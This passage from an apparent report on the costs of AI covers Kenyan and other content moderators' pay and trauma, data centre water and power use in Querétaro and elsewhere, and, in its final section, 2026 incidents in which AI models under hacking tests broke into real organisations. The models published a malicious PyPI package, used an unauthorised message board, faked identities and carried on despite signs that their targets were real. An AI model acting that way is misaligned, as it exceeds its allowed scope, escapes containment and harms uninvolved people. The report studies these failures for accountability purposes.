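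Recruitment could have biased the results in either direction. Gauthier and colleagues recruited the international sample by emailing contractors of a major technology company, and the invitation mentioned mental health, which may have attracted people who were already struggling. They also accepted only current moderators with at least three months in the job, which excluded anyone who had broken down and quit. They did not assess anyone before the job began. The study shows that many moderators are unwell, but not how many of them the work made ill.

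Longer daily exposure was not associated with worse symptoms. A likely reason is that most moderators in the study saw distressing material for about four hours a day or less, probably because of employer caps. Moderators in Kenya have described eight to ten hours a day of violent and explicit content, and the study provides little evidence about the effects of exposure that long.

### Sama, Meta and the Kenyan moderators

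Sama, a company based in San Francisco, employed people in Nairobi to moderate Facebook posts for Meta. In May 2022 Daniel Motaung, a South African who had worked there and pressed for better conditions, sued both companies. In February 2026 the labor court postponed a ruling, according to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre, and the case has yet to reach trial.

Meta replied at the time that it requires its partners to provide "industry-leading pay, benefits, and support" and commissions regular independent audits, Quartz reported. Sama had already denied paying unfairly, recruiting people without telling them enough, or offering too little mental health care (Mersie, 2022).

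A much larger case began in 2023, when Meta moved the moderation work from Sama to another outsourcing firm, Majorel, and Sama's moderators lost their jobs. A group of 185 moderators sued all three companies. They allege that they earned about $2.20 an hour while moderators in other countries got $18 to $20. The $2.20 figure is credible, since it is close to what Sama's contracts imply. The moderators also allege that they had too little medical cover and no dedicated psychiatrists. One man says nobody warned him at his interview about what he would see. On his first day he watched footage of militants in Nigeria making five men dig their own graves and then killing them. He kept working because he did not want to lose the job.

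A judge suspended the dismissals in March 2023, and the two sides agreed to mediation that August, but the case continued. Meta maintains that it never employed the moderators and that Kenyan courts cannot hear a claim against it. The Court of Appeal rejected the second argument in 2024. All three companies deny the allegations and say that professionals at the workplace looked after moderators' mental health.

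The group's strongest evidence is medical. More than 140 of the claimants were diagnosed with severe PTSD and other disorders, according to the Washington Examiner's *At least 140 Kenyans sue Meta over practices that caused 'severe PTSD'*, which is based on Guardian reporting. Dr Kanyanya, a psychiatrist who examined them, told the court that many were still in a precarious emotional state about a year after they stopped moderating. News Central's *Former Facebook Moderators in Kenya Sue Over Mental Health* reports that each claimant wants 20 million shillings for forced labor, 50 million for mental distress and 10 million for discrimination. The total is roughly $615,000 per person.

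Kanyanya examined people who were already suing, so the share with PTSD is a poor guide to the rate among moderators in general. The number diagnosed is more useful. Even if 1,000 people had done this work at Sama and everyone outside the lawsuit was well, the rate would still be 14 percent, well above the usual range for the general population. However, some claimants might have been ill before they joined, or the lawsuit might have encouraged them to report severe symptoms, and the diagnoses alone can't rule out either possibility.

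By 2026 Sama's work for Meta included training AI. On 16 April Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026) reported that Meta had ended the contract and that Sama had tried and failed to keep the work. Sama issued redundancy notices under Kenya's Employment Act, which entitles workers to at least fifteen days' pay for each completed year of service. A worker who earned 60,000 shillings a month and had been there for two years would be entitled to at least a month's wages, or about 60,000 shillings.

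Thirty former workers have since sued Meta and Sama, as Muthoni (2026) reported in *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*. One of them, identified in court papers as MAE, says that the material on the first day was entirely sexual, although the job description had not mentioned it, and that some of it showed violence against children and sexual content involving them. According to MAE, Sama responded to protests by giving workers a confidentiality agreement to sign. Later the team labeled video from Meta's Ray-Ban smart glasses, which MAE says included bombings and gunfights in real time. According to work schedules that another claimant filed as evidence, the working day had been seven hours, with 46 minutes of breaks and 28 minutes for well-being. In January 2026 it grew to almost eight and a half hours, and the break was cut to 30 minutes.

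MAE, who lost their job on 30 April, says that Sama declared the positions redundant after details of the glasses project leaked and workers asked the company to stop doing what they considered illegal. Sama says it cut the jobs because its client, Meta, left. Both could be true if Meta left because of the leak.

The claimants want the court to strike down the confidentiality agreement and award them 3.6 billion shillings, or about $28 million. Muthoni also reports the claim as 100 million shillings each, which would total 3 billion for 30 people, so one of the figures must be wrong.

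Meta was the client in all of these disputes. Although its reasons are contested, the workers in Nairobi lost their jobs each time it took its work away from Sama. In November 2026, the Oversight Lab, an African human rights group, was still calling for compensation for the moderators and tighter rules on outsourcing, according to *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health* (Ngugi, 2026).

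### Does the harm follow borders or contracts?

Data workers earn low wages in the United States as well as abroad. AWU-CWA and TechEquity surveyed 160 American data workers between April and July 2025 and interviewed 15. The median wage was $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, or $22,620 a year. A quarter relied on public assistance, and only 23 percent had health insurance from their employer.

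| | Pidoux and colleagues, mostly Kenya | AWU-CWA and TechEquity, United States |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 81, most no longer in the job | 160 |
| Recruitment | A moderators' union's network | Social media and worker networks |
| Typical pay | $251–500 a month | About $1,885 a month |
| Lack of psychological support | 75% | 62% |
| Sudden loss of work | 75% complained of sudden termination | 31% had faced suspension |

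The two surveys did not ask identical questions, and neither used a random sample. Unions helped run both, and people with complaints are more likely to answer a union's questionnaire. This makes the absolute numbers unreliable, but it affects both surveys, so the comparison between them is more reliable than either survey alone.

Pay depends heavily on the country where a rater works. The median hourly wage for American raters is about six times what a Sama moderator earned. Unpaid time depends more on the type of contract. In the American survey, 56 percent of independent contractors were not paid for training, against 10 percent of full-time employees, although the two groups had almost the same median hourly wage. Two thirds of all respondents spent at least three hours a week waiting at the computer for tasks, and most were not paid for it. For someone paid $15 an hour for 29 hours a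 week, three more unpaid hours would cut the effective wage to about $13.60, and eight would cut it to about $11.75. Independent contractors in the United States also have no right to a minimum wage or to workers' compensation, the insurance that covers injuries at work.

A moderator at Sama may have more legal protection than an American on Outlier, because Kenyan law gives employees notice and severance pay. But GIZ (2026), Germany's development agency, reports that many data workers in Asia and Africa have no written terms and fall outside national labor law. Scale AI stopped operating in Kenya and Nigeria without warning its workers or paying them, according to a report that Tighanimine and colleagues cite.

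The risk of psychological injury seems to depend more on the task than on pay or country. Using a questionnaire, Gauthier and colleagues found almost identical rates of probable PTSD among American moderators (26.3 percent) and the international group (25.9 percent), even though more than half of the Americans earned at least $90,000 a year and most of the others earned $30,000 or less. The study included only 19 Americans, so the match could be a coincidence. A good salary also makes it easier to quit or pay for a therapist, so the same symptoms may do more lasting damage in Nairobi than in Seattle.

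Meta ended a moderation contract in Spain, as it did in Kenya. Telus cut 2,062 jobs in Barcelona in 2025, according to The Straits Times' *Meta in Spanish lawsuit over mass content moderator layoffs* (2026). Living in a rich country did not protect these moderators from Meta's decision, but the main unions negotiated a package for them. A smaller union has gone to court to cancel the layoffs, which it calls retaliation. More than half of the workers had already begun legal action over pay that they say depended on their language and origin.

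The American survey also explains why people stay. Respondents valued working from home at hours they chose, and 34 percent reported a disability. For some of them, an office job was not a realistic alternative.

### Organizing and labor standards

Kenyan data workers have set up at least two organizations. The African Content Moderators Union grew out of the disputes with Meta, and the Data Labelers Association represents people who prepare training data. Their members are easy to replace and many have short contracts, so an employer who dislikes an organizer can let the contract lapse. Former moderators in the union believe this happened to them. Confidentiality agreements also make organizing harder, since a worker who describes conditions to a colleague at another firm could be in breach. The data protection requests were a way around this, because the company itself had to hand over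 the documents.

American workers have had more success in raising their pay, as the Appen raters' raise shows, but they too can lose the contract afterwards. Gill expects Telus to let him go when Missouri's minimum wage rises to $15. US law protects employees who organize, but not independent contractors.

The European Union's directive on platform work, which member states had to write into national law by 2 December 2026, presumes that people are employees if the platform controls what they do. It applies only to work done inside the EU. An Outlier worker in Madrid could rely on it, but a worker in Nairobi or the Outlier worker in Brighton, England, described in AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* could not.

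In March 2026, SOMO said the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN labor agency, was developing a binding standard for decent work on digital platforms. The standard could set minimum protections for people who label data through platforms, but ILO conventions bind only the countries that ratify them. It would also do more for Outlier's platform workers than for Sama's workers, who were already employees under Kenyan law when Meta's contract ended.

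## Who bears the risks of hosting data centers?

A client can end an outsourcing contract in Nairobi within weeks, but a data center stays where the company built it. The center employs few people, so most of the people it affects don't work there but share its water supply, power grid and air.

### How electricity becomes heat

Nearly all the electricity that processors draw turns into heat, and cooling equipment has to move that heat outdoors continuously or the machines shut down. *Estimating data center water use* (Masanet, 2026) describes the usual design as three loops. Air or liquid in the first loop picks up heat inside the server racks and passes it to a second loop, often of water cooled by a refrigeration machine called a chiller. The third loop carries the heat outside.

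Most of the water is lost in the third loop. In a cooling tower, warm water falls through moving air and some of it evaporates, taking heat with it. A dry cooler blows outdoor air over closed pipes, like a car radiator, and evaporates no water. Dry cooling has usually needed more electricity, so operators have had to choose between using more water and using more power. AI chips that tolerate warm coolant make the choice easier. If the coolant can enter the racks at 45°C, a dry cooler is sufficient until the outside air reaches about 40°C.

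Companies often call their cooling "closed-loop", which can be true of the loops inside the building even while a cooling tower on the roof evaporates water all day.

### A 100-megawatt example

If the computers in a data center draw 100 megawatts all year, they use 876 million kilowatt-hours of electricity. Masanet reviewed 31 studies and found that their estimates of the US average for water evaporated per kilowatt-hour in 2030 ranged from 0.22 to 2.5 liters. At those rates, the site would consume between 193 million and 2.2 billion liters a year. The low estimate assumes a large shift to advanced liquid cooling, and the high one assumes mostly air-cooled racks with evaporation outside.

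| Cooling | Liters per kWh | Liters a year | Same as indoor use of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry coolers all year | about 0 | up to 1.5 million, once, to fill the pipes | 8 US homes |
| Mostly advanced liquid cooling | 0.22 | 193 million | 1,000 US homes |
| Mostly air-cooled racks, evaporation outside | 2.5 | 2.19 billion | 11,500 US homes |

The last column uses Masanet's figure of 522 liters a day for an average American home. At 2.5 people per home, the same computers could need as much water as a village of 2,500 or a town of 29,000. This comparison understates the data center's effect on the local water supply, because homes return most of their indoor water through the sewers, while evaporated water is lost to that supply.

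Power plants use water too. Published figures run from zero to almost five liters per kilowatt-hour for most kinds of plant, but can be much higher for hydroelectric dams, whose reservoirs lose water to evaporation. At one liter per kilowatt-hour, the efficient site would add about 0.9 billion liters and the less efficient one about 1.5 billion, since it also uses more electricity for cooling. Counting this water narrows the gap between the two sites from elevenfold to about threefold. The people who live near the power plant may be far from the data center.

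Annual totals also don't show when data centers use water. Microsoft told the BBC that its sites in Querétaro, Mexico, cool with outside air for about 95 percent of the year and evaporate water only above 29.4°C. The sites used 40 million liters in fiscal 2025, according to BBC's *Thirsty data centres boom in drought-hit Mexico*. If nearly all of that went to cooling, they used it in about 440 hours, at some 90,000 liters an hour. That rate would match the indoor use of about 4,200 American homes, on the hottest days of the year. Operators can spread the demand by building storage tanks.

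### Power, fumes and noise

A large new customer can raise everyone's electricity bill. In PJM, the grid that serves 13 eastern US states and Washington, D.C., power plants are paid to be available at peak times. That payment rose from about $29 per megawatt-day in 2024–25 to $270 in 2025–26. PJM's independent market monitor attributed $9.3 billion of the $14.7 billion total for 2025–26 to existing and expected data centers. Utilities pass these costs on to households.

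Rich countries can carry the same burden for foreign companies, as Ireland does. American firms run many of its data centers. In 2024, data centers used 22 percent of the country's metered electricity, up from 5 percent in 2015 and more than all its urban homes used. The grid operator effectively stopped approving new data center connections around Dublin. In December 2025, the energy regulator began requiring large new data centers to provide generation or storage to match their own demand and to cover most of their annual use with new Irish renewable power. Ireland could impose these terms because companies badly wanted to be there.

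Data centers can also destabilize a grid by disconnecting suddenly. In July 2024, a fault on a power line in Northern Virginia led about 60 data centers to switch to backup systems at nearly the same moment, which removed 1,500 megawatts of demand from the grid. Operators had to cut generation quickly to keep the voltage from rising too high. Nobody lost power, but the incident worried regulators because the next group of data centers to disconnect could be much larger.

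The backup systems are usually diesel generators, whose exhaust harms the lungs. They run mainly during tests and outages, so the danger depends on how many there are, how often they run and how close the houses are. The danger is greater where generators supply the everyday power. In Memphis, Tennessee, Elon Musk's company xAI ran gas turbines at its data center before it had air permits. Opponents counted as many as 35 turbines, and the county later permitted 15. The site is near Boxtown, a mostly Black neighborhood that already had a lot of industry, so the dispute resembles the one in Warren County. *Artificial Intelligence, the Environment and Resource Conflict* (2025) mentions protests there about water and energy.

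Data center fans and chillers hum day and night. The noise is rarely loud enough to damage hearing, but neighbors can't stop it, and a third of Virginia's data centers are near homes, according to a 2024 review by the state legislature's audit commission. Dry coolers save water by moving more air, which can require more fans.

### Querétaro

Querétaro, a dry state northwest of Mexico City, has 72 percent of Mexico's installed data center capacity, according to Update Me's *La insuficiente red eléctrica limita expansión de centros de datos en Querétaro*. The state's weak power grid is holding back the larger centers that AI needs, so much of the existing capacity is probably used for ordinary cloud computing.

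Valdivia spent three months in Mexico doing ethnographic fieldwork, observing events and talking with the people involved. In October 2023 she joined a protest outside the city hall in the state capital by people from Maconí, an Indigenous and rural community about 150 kilometers away, who were demanding water. A man she calls Juan told her that the community's well had dried up and that fetching water took four hours a day. (Valdivia's shorter account of the same research gives the figure as eight hours.) People who could manage it carried 10 to 20 liters. At the time, Querétaro had 10 data centers operating and plans for 18 more.

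Juan blamed the lack of rain and a mine for the dry well, not data centers, which are an unlikely cause at that distance. Part of Valdivia's claim about Maconí is that the capital's industrial parks could end up using Maconí's water because the capital is short of it. Her fieldwork is better evidence of unequal access. A Microsoft subsidiary has a permit for one well that allows 25 million liters a year, or about 68,000 liters a day, equal to 3,400 of the heaviest loads that people carry to Maconí.

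Mongabay reports that in 2024 the state had its worst drought in a century, which affected 17 of its 18 municipalities, and that companies plan 32 new data centers. The number 32 seems to come from Teresa Roldán, a local activist, who told the BBC she had heard "there's going to be 32". She may have meant a total that includes existing centers. *Resistance blooms in Mexico's data centre valley* (Baptista and McDonnell, 2026) counted a dozen in operation and up to 10 more planned.

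The mapping group GeoComunes mapped 17 data centers and projects above the Valle de San Juan del Río aquifer, where registered extraction exceeds average recharge by 56.9 million cubic meters a year, according to El Economista's *Querétaro concentra 17 centros de datos y proyectos sobre un acuífero* (2026). All users together cause that deficit, and Microsoft's 40 million liters (40,000 cubic meters) equal 0.07 percent of it. Quadratín Querétaro's *Centro de datos mediano consume agua como hotel de 300 habitaciones* (2026) reports the state government's claim that a medium-sized center uses as much water as a 300-room hotel. At 400 liters per room per day, such a hotel would use 44 million liters a year, so the comparison is plausible for a center that cools mostly with air.

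Growth could change this. An executive at the American firm CloudHQ, which is building six centers in the state, expects the area's load to reach 900 megawatts. If computing used all of that power all year, the centers would consume 1.7 million cubic meters of water at 0.22 liters per kilowatt-hour, about 3 percent of today's deficit. At 2.5 liters, they would consume 19.7 million, or 35 percent. Data centers could remain a minor user of the aquifer or become a major one, depending on equipment that residents have no way to check. GeoComunes searched the public register of water rights and could tie only one permit directly to a data center. The state plans to publish the centers' water use in 2027.

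People in Viborillas, a town surrounded by data centers, told Baptista and McDonnell that they get water three days a week, and some had gone a month without it. Their campaign group also blames chicken farms, greenhouses, housing developments and car factories. Marco del Prete, the state official who led the effort to attract data centers, says the shortages began before the industry arrived. Both sides are probably right, and a town that already lacks water is the least able to supply another large user.

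There is less evidence on electricity. Félix Farfán, a taxi driver, says his monthly bill rose from 800 to 1,200 pesos and power cuts became more frequent after a data center opened nearby. Del Prete blames inadequate infrastructure, and Microsoft says it found no sign that its centers had contributed to blackouts or water shortages. A large new customer could make an overloaded grid fail more often, but only the utility's records could show whether that happened here.

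### Data centers as military targets

On 1 March 2026, early in the war between Iran and the United States and Israel, drones hit two data centers in the United Arab Emirates owned by Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. A nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain. AWS confirmed the damage within two days, according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026). Water from the firefighting caused further damage.

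Iran's Revolutionary Guard claimed the strikes on Amazon's data centers and said it attacked the company for supporting the US military. Iran said its aim in Bahrain was to learn what part the centers played in enemy military and intelligence work, according to *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE*. The laws of war protect civilian buildings unless their use makes an effective contribution to military action. A cloud provider can rent machines in the same building to a bank and an army, and outsiders cannot see which customers are inside, so the bank can share the army's risk of attack without knowing it.

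When Iran attacked Amazon data centers in the UAE and Bahrain, the people who lost service were mostly ordinary customers in the region. *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) reported that banking and payments failed. AWS divides each region into zones with separate buildings and power so that a fire in one leaves the others running. The strikes disabled two of the three zones in the UAE at once, according to TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*, so backup plans that relied on a neighboring zone did not work.

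Six months later, on 15 September, AWS said it could not restore anything stored only in one of the UAE zones, and its Bahrain region was effectively offline, according to Haranas (2026), in *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*. Most customers had rebuilt their systems elsewhere from backups or from data they could still reach.

Amazon and its customers shared the losses from the drone attack. Network World's *Amazon waives entire month's AWS charges after Iranian drone attack* (2026) reports that Amazon is replacing the equipment and waived all March charges in both regions. heise online's *After drone attack* reports that Amazon was still not billing customers in the UAE region in May. Customers, who are responsible for keeping their own remote backups, paid to move their systems and bore the loss of data and business. The waived charges do little to compensate companies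 that lost their records, and they don't help shoppers whose payments failed.

The strikes also changed the trade-offs for governments that host data centers. The UAE has considered building data centers underground, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*. Underground construction would protect the equipment more than the people living above it.

### What hosts receive and give up

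The New York Times (2025) found that governments from Mexico to Ireland have offered data centers cheap land, tax exemptions and access to resources. The best figures come from Virginia, which has the largest concentration of data centers in the world. The state gave up $928 million in sales tax in fiscal 2023 to attract them, and the legislature's audit commission estimated that each dollar of the exemption had brought back 48 cents in state revenue. Counties did better because they tax the buildings and equipment. In the five counties with the most established data center industries, data centers supplied up to 31 percent of local revenue. A poorer country can get a worse deal if its national government grants the exemption and its towns have little power to tax.

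Data centers create few permanent jobs. Virginia's auditors estimated that a typical one employs about 50 full-time workers, compared with about 1,500 at the peak of construction. In Querétaro, CloudHQ promises 900 permanent jobs from a $4.8 billion investment, or one for every $5.3 million. Microsoft said in 2020 that its $1.3 billion investment in Mexico would help create about 300,000 jobs, and local universities started new courses in the expectation of jobs. By 2025, 64 people worked in Microsoft's one data center in Mexico. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the 300,000 included jobs in many industries that would use Microsoft's services.

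Other benefits have been slow to arrive. In 2022, Microsoft and UN-Habitat, the UN agency for cities, announced 21 community projects worth $3.9 million in Querétaro. Reporters who visited the sites in late 2025 found that 19 were unfinished. Microsoft's mobile school did open, and the company says it has trained 1,200 people.

Querétaro also lets data centers skip environmental impact reports, which would normally state their water needs, because they count as service companies, Del Prete told Context (*Data centres lured to Mexico can avoid environmental reporting*). Groups that asked the government how much water it allots to data centers got no answer. Microsoft's well permit from the federal water agency, however, requires a meter and daily readings.

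In an Oxfam study, Bajo Erro, Pérez de la Mora and Félix López (2025) argue that the state put companies first. Cárdenas Cruz (2026) reports in *Querétaro resiente el costo digital* that, according to the study, public money went into strengthening the grid and that a project called El Batán would supply residents with surface and treated water while securing well water for the data centers. Residents also say they were pressured to sell land below its value. However, CloudHQ says it is spending $250 million on the infrastructure for its first 200 megawatts, so taxpayers are not paying for everything.

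The UAE bargained for computing power, which Querétaro did not get. In May 2025 it agreed with the United States on a planned 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. Reuters reported that a preliminary deal would let the country import 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, with a fifth going to the Emirati company G42 and the rest to American companies. In return, the UAE promised to fund data centers in the United States at least as large and powerful as its own. Although the UAE had money and cheap energy to offer, foreign companies would own most of the chips.

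Whether a data center serves people nearby depends on the work its computers do. A bank's payment system needs to be close to its users, and the Gulf outages hit local services because local companies were the customers. Developers can train AI models far from users, wherever power is available. Querétaro has some of both kinds of work. Ascenty, a Latin American operator, values the state's closeness to Mexico City, while Shaolei Ren, an engineer at the University of California, Riverside, told the BBC that a shortage of grid capacity is pushing American companies to look for power abroad.

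Caucaia, in northeastern Brazil, is a clearer case of hosting data centers for foreigners. The city often has drought emergencies, but it is close to undersea cables, which make it easy to serve customers in richer countries. Brazil offers tax breaks for building there. Laís Martins, a journalist at The Intercept Brasil, told Mongabay that officials held more than 80 meetings on data center policy in the capital and that the environment ministry attended none of them.

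## Who is exposed when AI models are tested?

Tests of AI models can expose outsiders, who get no warning of them. In 2026, models from four American developers broke into the computer systems of organizations that had no part in the testing. Some of these organizations did not notice the break-in until the developer told them.

### Why developers switch off safeguards

A common safeguard on the AI models that developers sell is a classifier, a separate program that checks what users ask and what the model produces, and blocks material such as instructions for a cyberattack. Before release, a developer needs to know what the model can do without that protection, because a user may find a way around the classifier or a thief may steal the model. A low score with the classifier running might only show that the classifier works. OpenAI (2026) therefore runs its hacking tests without classifiers,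 to estimate the most a model can do. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses such tests to design the safeguards for release.

The usual test is a capture-the-flag exercise. Testers set up a fictional company's network, hide a piece of data in it and instruct the model to break in and find it. Because the model has been told to attack, the main protection for everyone else is the barrier between the test computers and the internet. Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had largely relied on this one barrier.

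Developers also hire outside firms to build some of these tests. Contractors can build a wider variety of exercises than the developer's own staff, and their results carry more weight because they come from outside the company. They need access to the model with its safeguards reduced, often before its public release. Irregular, a security firm with Israeli founders, was the contractor in the tests that went wrong for Anthropic, Google and Meta. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, also tests models from American developers. In the first case to become public, OpenAI ran the test itself.

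### Hugging Face

Hugging Face was not a party to OpenAI's test, but OpenAI's models first entered its servers on 11 July 2026, looking for the answers. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself within days, but it still did not know whose models were responsible when it published *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July. OpenAI's own security alert came on 19 July. OpenAI connected the alert to the intrusion the next day and had told Hugging Face and the public by 21 July.

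The models obtained credentials, internal datasets and a limited amount of private data, and copied some private test material into a public dataset. Hugging Face found no tampering with the models its users download, but it had to rebuild machines, replace credentials and hire forensic specialists, and it advised all its users to replace their access tokens. The investigation was harder because commercial AI models refused to analyze the attack logs, as their safeguards could not distinguish a victim from an attacker. The company instead ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download, on its own computers.

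OpenAI had some warning before the models breached Hugging Face. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how, in late May, an internal team saw a model using the internet without permission. After a related outage in early July, security staff made repairs without understanding the wider problem, and testing resumed. OpenAI now says some of these signals should have led to an earlier response. It estimates its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

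OpenAI asked two American research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate. METR is a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The groups found that roughly 700 copies of the models had directly attacked Hugging Face over six days (Washington Examiner, *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident*, 2026). About 1,200 copies exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that OpenAI had not authorized. OpenAI limited the review to events between 7 and 13 July (Fortune, 2026). The review is good evidence of the scale of the attack, but it leaves out the warnings in May and the days before Hugging Face learned who was responsible.

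OpenAI joined the forensic work and gave Hugging Face access to a program that lets defenders use OpenAI's models for security. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, is not suing, but he also wants the complete records of what the models did and $100 million worth of computing power, according to TechSpot's *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (2026). OpenAI had not agreed by late July, and neither company seems to have announced a deal since.

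Others had less bargaining power. The models also took over an application run by a customer of Modal Labs, a New York cloud company, and used it as a base for further attacks. Modal confirmed this a week after OpenAI's announcement. Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026) quotes Modal as saying that the customer had left the application open to anyone. In all, the models used four accounts on four outside services. OpenAI promised to notify the owners of the services but has not named the account holders or their countries.

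Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement, and on 4 August a group of US state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI, criticizing the company for failing to confirm that its supposedly isolated test environment was in fact isolated (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). A victim in another country would have to rely on a government with less influence over a company in San Francisco.

### The organizations Claude entered

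OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. It found three incidents, involving six runs. The company had not noticed any of them at the time, although the earliest dated from April. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says the company notified the three organizations on 27 July and told the public three days later. By then it had reached only two of them, and neither had detected anything.

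In the most serious incident, Claude Opus 4.7 obtained credentials and several hundred rows of data from a real company that had the same name as the fictional target. Anthropic later added that the model had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. Those users had no connection to Anthropic, so they would hear about it only if the affected company told them.

The second incident reached more people. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry where most Python programmers get their software. PyPI's security systems removed it after about an hour, but 15 real systems ran it. One of them belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's stolen credentials to enter its database. In the third incident, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. Anthropic's count of three organizations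 includes only those whose systems the models entered, so it leaves out most owners of the other 14 systems and the 9,000 targets.

The search had also missed some runs. While collecting records for METR in August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many tests unrelated to hacking. A first pass picked out 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed them. This search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. That is fairly reassuring, though the result depends on one Anthropic model recognizing misconduct by others.

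By September, Anthropic had notified everyone it counted as affected. It said in July that it was working to repair the damage with the two organizations it had reached. It has not announced any payments, named the victims, or said which countries they are in.

### Google, Meta and the UK institute

Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems in May. Irregular informed Google in late July, but Google did not tell the public until The Wall Street Journal reported the story in September, according to TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026). Google says that it notified the victims, that the model did no damage, and that the model stopped each time it recognized that the target was real. Google has not named the companies or the version of Gemini, so outsiders can't check its claim about the damage.

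Even less is public about Meta. In August it confirmed that one of its models had broken into an outside service during a test with Irregular, and it blamed a configuration error. It is unclear who the victim was, when Meta told them or whether they received any help.

In the British case, the testers had deliberately connected the model to the internet, which was the UK AI Security Institute's normal practice at the time. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) acknowledges that in nine of 43 runs in July, Claude Mythos 5 took actions outside the test that affected real people and organizations. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the model created fake identities and submitted malicious code on GitHub, where programmers share and review code. It also tried to trick a real developer into accepting such code.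 The institute published its own report on 4 August and no longer gives models internet access as standard. There is no public record of what help the people affected received.

The British institute's nine runs in 43 are about one in five, while the six runs in Anthropic's first search were about one in 23,500. The rates differ mostly because most of Anthropic's tests had no internet connection. The British rate is a better guide to how often Mythos 5 harmed outsiders when it could reach them, but 43 runs is a small sample, and the institute counts more than break-ins as unsanctioned actions.

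| Developer (all US) | Tester | Country of victims | Who noticed first | Time from intrusion to notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | OpenAI | US for Hugging Face and Modal, otherwise not public | Hugging Face | About 10 days |
| Anthropic, three incidents | Irregular | Not public | Anthropic | At least three months for the earliest |
| Anthropic, January incident | Irregular | Not public | Anthropic | At least six months |
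| Google | Irregular | Not public | Irregular | About two months or more |
| Meta | Irregular | Not public | Not public | Not public |
| Anthropic, British test | UK AI Security Institute | Not public | The institute | Not public |

All the victims whose country is public are American, so these incidents are clear examples of externalities but not yet of exported risk. But a model that can reach the internet can harm an organization anywhere, and organizations without security staff are the least likely to notice.

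### Who answers for an outside tester

One contractor's tests led to break-ins involving three competing developers. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* concludes that the problem lies in the supply chain for tests, not in failures of individual models. This is partly right, because a shared contractor can repeat the same mistake for every client, and each developer gave it a powerful model without confirming that the tests were sealed. But OpenAI's case involved no contractor, and the British institute had opened the connection deliberately.

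Anthropic attributed the open connection to a misunderstanding with its partner. It said that both sides could have checked the setup or monitored the runs, and that it was making its fixes as if the responsibility were its own. It acknowledged that it had monitored some risky tests but usually reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards, and that the biggest gap was in outside tests. Irregular told Axios in July that its own investigation was continuing (*Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing*).

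Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models and resumed them under new conditions. Testers must now commit to keeping the test off the internet by default, verifying this before every evaluation, and having the model try to escape under supervision. They must also state which targets are in scope, check that the task can be solved, and monitor each run in real time. These conditions all aim to prevent intrusions, but they do not set a deadline for notifying outsiders who are harmed or specify who pays for repairs.

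Outside testing does not always go wrong. METR (2026) said in August that an initial scan of its own tests found no evidence of a model hacking a third party.

### What went wrong inside the models

In July, Anthropic called the first three incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The harness is the software that runs the test. Its prompts said the models had no internet access, so it seemed reasonable for them to treat real systems as part of the exercise.

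In September, Anthropic withdrew much of this defense, saying it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote in their reasoning about being in a simulation. Researchers had since restarted Mythos 5 from points midway through the PyPI incident, with the evidence edited to make it clearer that the internet was real. The model became more likely to mention possible harm but mostly carried on, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 had recognized that its target was a real company and attacked it anyway, assuming the company was part of the exercise.

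Anthropic now describes two forms of misaligned behavior: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and recklessness, a willingness to cause harm to finish a task. Anthropic found no sign that the models had goals of their own or tried to conceal what they did. In a simulated copy of the PyPI incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The simulation may not predict what models do on the real internet.

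The two explanations imply different ways to protect bystanders. If the fault were purely operational, sealing the tests properly would be enough. Anthropic still believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents, which is probably true. But a sealed environment can fail, as OpenAI's did, and what happens to outsiders then depends on how the model behaves. The British test makes the purely operational explanation harder to defend, because nobody there had left the connection open by mistake.

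METR is also investigating the four incidents. Its agreement with Anthropic gives it access to transcripts and employees for an initial eight weeks, which the two sides can extend. The initial period would have ended around early November. METR does not appear to have published any findings on these incidents yet.

### Trials on poorer populations

Researchers worried long before 2026 that companies would try out immature technology on people in poorer countries. Exporting research that would not pass ethical review at home is called "ethics dumping". Shakir Mohamed, Marie-Therese Png and William Isaac applied the idea to AI in *Decolonial AI* (2020). They argued that Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy, had tried out its tools on elections in Nigeria in 2015 and Kenya in 2017, intending to use them in the United States and Britain. They said it did so partly because data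 protection laws were weaker in Nigeria and Kenya. Kenya's 2017 election came after both the Brexit referendum and the 2016 American election, so the dates support only part of this argument.

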